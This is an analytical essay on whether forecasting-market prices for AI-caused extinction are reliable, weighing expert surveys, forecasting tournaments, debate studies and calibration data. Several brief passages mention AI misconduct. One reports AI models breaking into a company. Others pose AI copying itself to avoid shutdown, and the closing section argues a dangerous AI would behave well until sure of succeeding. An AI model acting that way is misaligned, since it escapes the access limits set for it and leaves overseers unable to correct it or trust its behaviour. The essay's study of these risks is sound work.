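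Similar evidence exists for tests of movement. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models changed their minds in predictable directions as they reasoned. In 51 of 54 set-ups where a model reasoned step by step, it tended to become more confident in its initial view. On forecasting questions, more predictable changes went with worse Brier scores. The study could not show the same link when models predicted which research papers a conference would accept.

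All of this research is on language models, and most of it uses questions that people could settle within months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the link holds over several years. Even a strong correlation would only help to rank forecasters, not to tell whether 14% was the right price for a particular event.

Prices can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. One crowd might give AI-caused extinction by 2030 a 1% chance while another gives it 10%. Both could lower their numbers at the expected rate as years passed without extinction, and both could adjust their odds by the same factor after every piece of news. A crowd that put every extinction question at 0% would do even better on most of these checks, because its prices would never contradict each other or move too much.

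## Do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments confirm the price?

If the prices on one site can agree with each other and all be wrong, it makes sense to compare them with estimates from elsewhere. Logan Zoellner did this in a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a forum popular with the rationalist movement. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, he took Manifold's 13% as a stand-in for expert opinion and started his own estimate from there. He then allowed one bit of evidence for all the arguments he considered weak but not worthless, which took him to 30%. (One bit doubles the odds, so he should have got 23%.)

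A commenter objected that the market could only resolve one way. Zoellner replied that Manifold, Metaculus and expert surveys agreed on 5% to 10%, so none of them was likely to be wildly flawed. The reply to him was that their agreement showed only that the sources were highly correlated.

### When agreement is evidence

Zoellner's argument works if the methods make separate mistakes. Suppose two people weigh a parcel on different scales and both read 7 kg. It would be an odd coincidence if both scales were wrong by the same amount. But if the manufacturer had calibrated both scales with the same faulty weight, they would agree however wrong they were.

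Each estimate is the figure that the evidence supports plus an error, and the two estimates may share part of that error. The shared part cancels when we subtract one estimate from the other, so a small gap suggests that the separate errors are small but doesn't show whether the shared error is. Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the shared error either. If the errors of two equally good estimates have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of either one. This is 71% with no correlation but 97% with a correlation of 0.9, at which point the second estimate adds almost nothing.

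Zoellner also mentioned a Metaculus study in which about ten forecasters did nearly as well as a much larger crowd. He inferred that asking ten random experts would be almost as good as running a market. But this finding may support his critic more than him. If forecasters' errors were independent, the average of a thousand forecasts would typically have a tenth of the error of an average of ten. If crowds stop improving long before they reach a thousand forecasters, one likely reason is that nearly all forecasters share most of the remaining error.

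A survey would be a fully independent check only if the respondents hadn't seen the traders' answers, had formed their views from different evidence, and weren't subject to the same biases. Surveys do avoid one important bias, because respondents aren't paid according to what happens, so the missing payout can't distort their answers as it can distort a price. If a survey and a market agreed, that would be some evidence that traders weren't avoiding YES just because it can't pay.

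The other conditions are doubtful. Researchers and traders have read many of the same arguments, and traders follow the surveys. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), 49 traders bet on what the next survey of AI researchers would find. One comment on that market, apparently by a trading bot, suggests that respondents use 5% as a placeholder for a small but real risk. If traders do the same, both groups will give similar numbers without having learned much about AI.

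The methods may not have agreed. Zoellner's own figure for Manifold was outside his range of 5% to 10%, and Metaculus was well below it. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Metaculus forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 1.9% that year. In late 2025 it was 2%.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. It got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents gave a mean probability of 18.3%, and a median of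 10%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. The 1,321 who answered the same question gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% in about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People like round numbers, and if most choose either 5% or 10%, the median can double when a small minority changes its mind. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to put the median at 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported that between 41.2% and 51.4% gave more than 10% in the 2023 survey, depending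 on the wording. It also called the 5% the mean prediction, but the mean was three times as high.

A price of 14% is higher than the latest survey's median and lower than its mean, so whether the survey supports that price depends partly on which average is used.

Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts emailed replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results are too high. If everyone who didn't reply would have said 1%, the mean for the whole group would be below 3%. That extreme case is unlikely, and the 2023 team found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but nobody can check whether the people who didn't reply were less worried. The results could also be too low. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

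Respondents are experts on AI, but that doesn't make them experts on extinction. In a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a defender of the survey points out that very few respondents had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have made people trust it less than they should.

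### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts question covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline, while Dillard's market covers only extinction and ends in 2100. To compare them, we would need to know how much of the respondents' 10% was for extinction alone. A commenter on a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. At that ratio, a 10% answer would imply a 2% chance of extinction, which matches Metaculus and is a seventh of Manifold's price.

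Small changes in the question's wording also affect the answers. Another version in the same series of surveys asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. According to a comment on Manifold's market about the survey, its median was 10% in every round up to 2023, while the general question had a median of 5% in 2023. Failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than the general case. Different people answered each version, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but a group that gives a higher number to the narrower event probably hasn't thought hard about either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a third version, which added "within the next 100 years".

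AI Impacts also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 38% gave at least 10% to the worst outcome, somewhat fewer than on the direct questions, perhaps because the list reminded them of the alternatives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the direct question. The difference gives that criticism some support but is too small to explain away the result.

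Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open question. That doesn't contradict a 10% estimate, since someone can think a disaster is fairly unlikely and worry more about deepfakes.

The choice of respondents can matter far more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their mean answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%. This survey took place two years after the AI Impacts one, changed the question slightly, and offered ranges instead of a blank space. But most of the difference between the two results is probably because people who go to an event on AI risk are more worried than most AI researchers. Traders in a market on AI risk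 are also self-selected.

### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its most recent figures on AI catastrophe come from a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

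The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of AI causing this by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Greek site Insider.gr.

These are upper limits on the chance of extinction, unless it happened so slowly that fewer than a tenth of people died in any five years. So the typical expert on the panel should give extinction by 2100 a probability of no more than 5%, far below Manifold's 14%. The relative difference is much larger for 2030. Even the lower of Manifold's two prices for extinction by then, 5% at the start of 2025, was about 17 times the probability the panel's experts gave in 2026 for a smaller disaster. The year and a half between the two estimates explains only a little of that difference.

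Experts also gave forecasts for different rates of AI progress. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. So a Manifold trader who was certain of rapid progress would still be more worried than the typical expert who assumed it. The panel answered before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so the experts may be more worried now.

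A looser definition of catastrophe gives much higher numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts that MIT researchers organized. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. It counted $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

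The Forecasting Research Institute has also started collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading language models in September was a 0.47% chance of AI killing at least 10% of people by 2030 and a 12.3% chance by 2100. The 2100 figure is close to Manifold's, but it is poor evidence that Manifold's price is accurate, because language models are trained on human writing that includes the surveys, the forum arguments and probably the market prices.

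### The tournament of 2022

Survey respondents spend a few minutes on a question and have no reason to get it right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people spent months on such questions. Roughly half were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on particular risks, such as AI or pandemics.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a forecasting tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them online in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart, and could revise their answers. Next, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined teams debated and revised their forecasts again. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once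 more.

The organizers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they had the same problem as Manifold, since they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay anyone. So they also asked people to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say and rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring.

AI-caused extinction meant that AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the final medians from Hadshar, with separate rows for the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts.

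| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters who best predicted others (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts who best predicted others (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. IDM reported the tournament's result for this century as "near 3 per cent", which is only the experts' number.

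Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Few participants changed their views, according to the Longterm Wiki. Too few people may have taken part for the discussion to change many minds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined in.

People might disagree about extinction because they disagree about when very powerful AI will arrive. To test this, the organizers asked participants afterwards to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

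The gap also appeared outside AI. Clancy, who studied the risks of engineered viruses, estimates that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. He leans towards the superforecasters. Others might reply that superforecasters earned their records on political and economic questions that were resolved within a year or so.

### Why predicting others isn't the same as being right

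The people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk than the rest. Among superforecasters, the best predictors' median for extinction by 2100 was less than a quarter of the whole group's. Among AI experts, it was less than a tenth. This doesn't necessarily mean that better forecasters are less worried, or that the low numbers are more accurate.

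But nobody compared these forecasts with events. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% risk, but most people in a tournament say 1%. A participant who believes 1% and assumes that others agree will score very well, while someone who believes 20% and assumes the same will score badly, even though 20% is the estimate the evidence supports. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so a high score may partly show that somebody holds the majority view.

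Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may know one another's habits. The group of best predictors among the experts has only five people, so one or two unusual members could shift its median a long way.

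The result has some value because people who score well on this measure also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, so it may identify careful thinkers. But we don't know whether they are also more accurate on a question about 2100, and a method that rewards agreement can't detect an error that everybody makes.

It is also easy to mistake a prediction of other people's opinions for a prediction of events. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise a published result after a blogger found an error involving a question of this kind, as readers discuss in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

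### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with fewer people and a single topic. They recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, helped find the worried experts. The participants read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

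At the start of the debate, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, at 0.10%, and the median worried expert put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate didn't cause all of this small change. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

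Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure. Both sides also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 somebody would build AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields.

The sceptics and the worried experts differed in what they took as normal. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. The worried experts thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

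The researchers then asked the participants for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A worked example in the study shows why even strong evidence would have so little effect. A sceptic who starts at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming discovery. If it happens, he raises his estimate to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, he lowers it to about 0.4%. The bad news would more than triple his estimate but still leave it far below 20%.

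The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried expert in 2045. A question with a deadline of 2100, which falls between those dates, reflects almost all of their disagreement about timing.

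### Two camps and one number

Suppose half of a crowd puts the risk at 0.4% and the other half at 20%, much like the groups in these studies. The obvious summary is the arithmetic mean, (0.4% + 20%)/2, or 10.2%. Another is the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptics' odds are 0.004/0.996, or about 0.00402, and the worried half's are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The square root of their product gives odds of about 0.0317, or a probability of 3.1%.

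The two methods suit different assumptions. If an onlooker thinks one camp has the right number but has no idea which, she should give each a 50% chance of being right, which makes her own probability 10.2%. If she thinks both camps have misjudged the odds by the same factor in opposite directions, 3.1% makes more sense, because its odds are about eight times the sceptics' and an eighth of the worried camp's.

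The median isn't helpful when the camps are equal in size, because any number between 0.4% and 20% has half the crowd on each side. If one more sceptic joins, the median becomes 0.4%.

If the camps have equal amounts of mana, the market price equals the arithmetic mean of their forecasts in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. In Manski's model, where every trader stakes everything, the price rises to 20%, because at any lower price half of the mana is spent on YES shares.

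| Way of combining the camps | 0.4% and 20% | 0.04% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Market where everyone stakes everything | 20% | 20% |

In the last column, the sceptics have cut their estimate to a tenth of what it was. The arithmetic mean hardly changes and the market price doesn't change at all, so anyone who sees only the price would miss that half the crowd has become much less worried. The geometric mean does respond to the cut, so it is also sensitive to people who add an extra zero without thinking. A single answer of 0% makes it zero, whatever everyone else answers.

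*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that well-known people's published estimates range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Almost any number can be a reasonable summary of estimates that vary this widely.

### When disagreement makes a price fragile

A price is fragile if it could easily change without any change in the evidence. If one camp's forecast is 0.4%, the other's is 20%, and they hold equal amounts of mana, the arithmetic mean is 10.2%. The mean falls to 6.9% if the worried camp holds only a third of the mana, and rises to 14% if it holds 69%. Dillard's price could therefore halve if some worried traders lost interest and left the market.

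In an election market, the better-informed camp would tend to win mana from the other until the price moved toward its estimate. In a market on extinction, neither camp can do that before 2100, so the price keeps depending on who chooses to trade.

People can also disagree because some know things that others don't. The price is then fragile in a different way, because it should move once they share what they know. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to test. If sceptics revise their estimates as soon as they hear the other side's evidence, the earlier price had left that evidence out. But in the debate study, both sides heard the evidence for eight weeks and kept their estimates, which suggests that they mostly weighed the same evidence differently.

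In that case, neither camp is necessarily making a mistake, and the average only shows how the crowd divides. Changes in the price might still be informative, because traders could respond sensibly to news even though no evidence had settled where the price should start. For example, if researchers published a finding that doubled everybody's odds, the sceptics would go from 0.4% to 0.8%, the worried camp from 20% to 33%, and the average from 10.2% to 17%.

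However, this works only if both camps interpret news the same way, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that they often wouldn't. The worried group cared most about questions on research into keeping AI under control, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems visibly trying to gain power. A discovery could change one camp's forecasts a lot and the other's very little, and the change in price would again depend on how much mana each camp held.

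The people within each camp may also be unsure of their own numbers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts on the institute's panel accounts for only about half of the variation in forecasts across all their questions. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty. An expert who says 5% may have been nearly as willing to say 1% or 15%.

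For some decisions, the disagreement doesn't matter much. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts divided an imaginary $10,000 among extinction risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the debate study said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Both camps could give a government the same answer on whether to fund safety research, but probably not on whether to halt AI development.

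Rosenberg and colleagues also found that, for both groups, one of the most informative things to learn by 2030 would be whether their own peers had changed their minds. That is reasonable if people trust their peers to notice new evidence, but it means that the opinions of 11 sceptics, or of 800 traders, are not independent. If a few respected people in one camp changed their minds, many others might follow, and the price could move a long way on little new evidence.

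## Does accuracy on other questions carry over to extinction?

Surveys and tournaments don't confirm the price, so its defenders may point to the forecasters' record on other questions instead. Manifold has resolved many thousands of questions. If events it prices at 14% happen about 14% of the time, perhaps people should believe its price on extinction too. People reason similarly about individuals, trusting their long-range forecasts because their short-range ones were well calibrated. The forum post *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* says this is probably unavoidable to some extent.

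The argument assumes that whatever made the earlier forecasts accurate is also present in an extinction market. The traders behind Manifold's record expected a payout if they were right and usually got it within months. The events they bet on happened often enough for people to count them, and most were familiar, such as elections and product launches. An extinction market has different incentives and a longer time horizon, and it concerns a rarer and less familiar event.

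### How good the record is

Forecasting platforms have a good record overall. The developer wasabipesto, who built the sites Calibration City and Brier.fyi using public data from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, concluded that prediction markets are "pretty well calibrated". An essay in Asterisk describes thousands of Metaculus forecasts over more than ten years as well calibrated, though its author used to work at Metaculus.

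Average scores can make a record look better than it is. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 for 7,661 resolved markets. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that score by being about 97% sure of every answer, so most of these questions must have been nearly settled when the prices were recorded. The choice of questions also matters on Metaculus. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported a community Brier score of 0.126, but a reader who later tried to select the same questions got 0.092.

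Metaculus's record shows that people can forecast well without money at stake. But Metaculus forecasters receive a score and find out what happened, so they can learn from their mistakes, which nobody could do after underestimating extinction. Traders on Manifold and the real-money exchanges also correct each other's errors for profit, and they mostly have no reason to do so in an extinction market.

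### Are low prices accurate?

*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that markets can forecast well overall and still be miscalibrated in some price ranges, and that errors often concentrate near 0% and 100%. Prices on extinction are mostly low, so the most relevant part of the record on other questions is calibration at low prices.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. People who bought shares for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. The pricing errors behind these losses look small on a calibration chart. If shares that cost 5 cents win 3% of the time, the price is two points too high, but buyers lose 40% of their money before fees. An error of two points is too large for somebody who wants to know whether the risk of extinction is 1% or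 2%.

These prices all came from the last ten days before a market closed, when low prices should be most accurate. The Polymarket analysis found good calibration at the extremes, but a reader objected that it assumed prices were spread evenly within each range. If most shares in the 0% to 10% range cost 1 cent, far fewer than 5% of them should resolve YES in a calibrated market.

Low prices can also be badly wrong when the world changes suddenly. Asterisk cites a Kalshi question on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 COVID cases in the last week of December 2021. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the question traded at 3%, and it later resolved YES. One miss proves little, since events priced at 3% should sometimes happen, and the COVID markets averaged only $8,000 in trading. But traders who expect the future to resemble last month will make this mistake repeatedly, and extinction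 would be an extreme break with the past.

### How many rare events a test needs

Suppose a platform correctly gives each of many unrelated events a 5% chance. The chance that none of the first 20 happens is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so 20 NO answers in a row wouldn't show that the platform's probabilities were too high. A run with no YES answers becomes less than 5% likely only after about 60 questions. For rarer events, it takes many more.

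| Probability of each event | Questions before seeing none is less than 5% likely |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters on AI extinction by 2100, in 2022) | 787 |

This test detects mispricing only if the events a platform prices as unlikely hardly ever happen. If events priced at 5% happen 3% of the time, an observer needs roughly 630 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

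The questions must also be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI advances very fast, in which case each of 60 alarming events has a 17% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 1% chance. Each event's overall probability is still 5%, but the chance that none happens is now 41%, because there is a 75% chance that AI advances more slowly, which makes all 60 events unlikely at once. Sixty questions about AI may therefore be much weaker evidence than 60 questions about rainfall in different cities.

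### Distant deadlines

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that events priced at 20% on Intrade happened 15.3% of the time. For political events, the figure was 10.9%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. But the markets lasted 205 days on average, and the longest lasted 649 days. Dillard's market will take about 40 times as long as the longest of these to resolve.

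Page and Clemen also found trades at extreme prices that their model couldn't explain, because the interest traders gave up by tying up their money should have outweighed any profit. They suggest that some of these traders liked to gamble or wanted to use the price to send a message, and that in long-term markets such traders may be the only ones left at extreme prices. If so, even a long record of accurate prices from profit-seekers would be weak evidence about the traders who set the price on extinction.

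The evidence from Manifold is weaker. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 forum post, compared prices with outcomes. Prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after opening, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point three days before resolution. In markets that lasted a year, the early price was hardly better than predicting the average rate of YES answers for every question, and a market that runs until 2100 is still near its beginning.

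However, the analysis left out markets that resolved within a week. If a market is on whether something will happen by December, and it happens on the third day, this filter removes a YES result and makes the remaining prices look too high. After a reader pointed out the general problem, the author agreed to withdraw the post and redo the analysis. Thousands of questions about New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved YES, probably also account for much of the apparent bias.

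### Which record applies to AI?

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how far prices needed correcting. The simplest correction raises the odds implied by the price to a power b. The price needs no correction if b is 1, and is too close to 50% if b is more than 1. On Kalshi, the average b was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained.

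Correcting 14% with a b of 1.32 gives about 8%. But b varies by subject, and the choice of subject makes a large difference.

| Subject of Kalshi markets, over a month from closing | b | Corrected value of a 14% price |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.73 | 4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 8% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 10% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 15% |

These corrections leave out Le's second adjustment, which accounts for any general tendency towards YES or NO. AI extinction isn't among the study's six subjects. One could argue that it resembles politics, because traders hold strong opposing convictions, or finance, because it depends on technology and investment. The study also excludes prices below 5 cents, so it can't be used to correct forecasts of 1% or 2%.

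All of these corrections may be wrong for extinction. For example, Antweiler's explanation of why unlikely, distant events are overpriced depends on YES buyers expecting to collect, and no one could collect after extinction.

There is little direct evidence on AI questions. Asterisk judges the AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket too low in quality to help anyone make a decision, and a commenter on the older Metaculus analysis says the site did worse on AI than on other subjects. The withdrawn Manifold analysis covered 464 questions tagged "AI safety", 24% of which resolved YES. Giving each question a 24% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.184. The market's early prices scored about 0.164, an improvement of 11%, compared with 25% for questions on American politics. Near resolution, the improvement on AI safety questions reached 66%, so traders can forecast such questions once most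 of the evidence is available, but they would have to forecast extinction long before that point.

### What the 2022 tournament's first results show

The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about the near future as well as about extinction, so researchers could check whether the two kinds of forecast were related. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored the forecasts on those 38 questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

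Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

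The success of the no-change rule is a reason to doubt that accuracy on other questions carries over to extinction. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The rule would give human extinction a probability of 0% every year, and if that were wrong, nobody would be left to record the error.

Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

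| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results. Treated as a single surprise, with average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7%, they favour the experts' forecasts by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

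The experts may also just expect faster progress in general. On climate technology, where different experts answered the questions, their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters said 0.32 million, which was closer to the real figure of 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did, and that happened to be right for AI.

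Both groups underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their extinction forecasts. But it doesn't establish that those forecasts were too low, because faster progress doesn't settle how dangerous the resulting systems are, and the two groups disagreed mostly about that.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their forecasts of any long-term risk, with all correlations close to zero. This weakens the case for the low extinction forecasts of those who best predicted other participants' answers, since participants who were more accurate about real events did not tend to give lower forecasts.

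The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A YES would count heavily against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but a NO would favour it only slightly, by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.91.

### Counting smaller disasters

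Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Disasters that leave survivors are an obvious proxy. A set of markets could cover whether AI will kill at least 100 people, 10,000 people and a million people. People could check the lower thresholds often and use them to estimate the top one, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts.

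Suppose reliable markets gave an 8% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people and a 4% chance of one that kills at least a million. The probability halves when the death toll rises a hundredfold. The world's population of about 8 billion is 8,000 times a million, which is nearly two more hundredfold increases. If the pattern continued, the chance of extinction would be about 1%. If any AI that could kill a million people would kill everybody, the chance would be 4%, which is the highest value consistent with the market prices.

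This relies on the million-death price being right, and that price may be too low if most disasters of that size leave nobody to collect on YES. The lower steps avoid this problem but are further from the event people want to estimate.

What counts as an AI disaster can also be unclear. A reader asked the creator of Manifold's death-toll series whether it would count if a laboratory used AI to design a pathogen that killed more than 10 million people. The creator hadn't decided, but leaned towards counting such a disaster less if it clearly resulted from a human blunder or if the laboratory had a poor safety record. Traders who expect the same number of deaths could therefore disagree about the price.

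### Questions that would change the estimate

Another approach is to ask about earlier events that would change people's estimate of extinction. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, and a conditional tree links several such questions, from nearer events to more distant ones. lbiii's extinction question belongs to the Metaculus series "Conditional Trees: AI Risk". In a related question from that series, 34 forecasters put an 80% chance on the policy response being insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. Nobody can score their forecast unless such a disaster happens.

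Say a pessimist gives a 10% chance that by 2035 AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people but leaves survivors. She thinks the chance of extinction by 2100 is 40% if this happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is therefore

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.5%

Whether the disaster happens is an informative question for her because the answer will move her estimate to either 40% or 5%. The average squared change is 0.011, or 14% of her initial uncertainty of 0.078 (again measured as p(1 − p)). If she thinks a model is equally likely to pass or not pass some test by 2035, and that a YES would move her estimate to 9% and a NO to 8%, the average squared change for that question is 0.000025. By this measure, the disaster question is about 440 times as informative as the test question.

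An optimist might also give the disaster a 10% chance, but put extinction at 4% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. His overall estimate is 0.85%, a tenth of hers. In 2035 they will receive the same score, but their extinction estimates will still differ by a factor of ten: hers will be 5% and his 0.5% if there has been no disaster, or 40% and 4% if there has been one.

A tree can settle disagreements about events that survivors can observe. More branches might help by breaking the path to extinction into smaller steps, such as whether AI systems evade shutdown and whether people regain control afterwards. But the last step, from an event that humanity survives to extinction, always depends on a probability that nobody can score. In the eight-week debate, one of the best questions the researchers found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

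### What if there is no smaller disaster first?

The main objection to these substitutes is that extinction might come without a smaller disaster first. An AI system capable of killing everyone would have a reason to behave well until it was sure of succeeding, because a failed attempt would lead people to shut it down. Years without a serious AI accident would then be poor evidence of safety.

How much we can learn about extinction risk from earlier events depends on how likely a smaller AI disaster is to come first. Two people might both give a 10% chance of extinction between 2035 and 2100, and agree that if humanity is going to survive the century, there is a 5% chance of a smaller disaster by 2035. But if extinction is coming, one thinks a smaller disaster is 90% likely by 2035, while the other thinks it is 20% likely. If 2035 arrives without a disaster, the first should lower her estimate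 of extinction from 10% to 1.2%, while the second should lower his only to 8.6%.

The creator of the death-toll series replies that the no-warning claim needs support. Plagues, wars and financial crises come in many sizes, and small ones are far more common than large ones. A jump from a few AI-caused deaths to billions would be far from that pattern, and the creator doubts that the thought experiments of people who expect one are strong enough to justify it.

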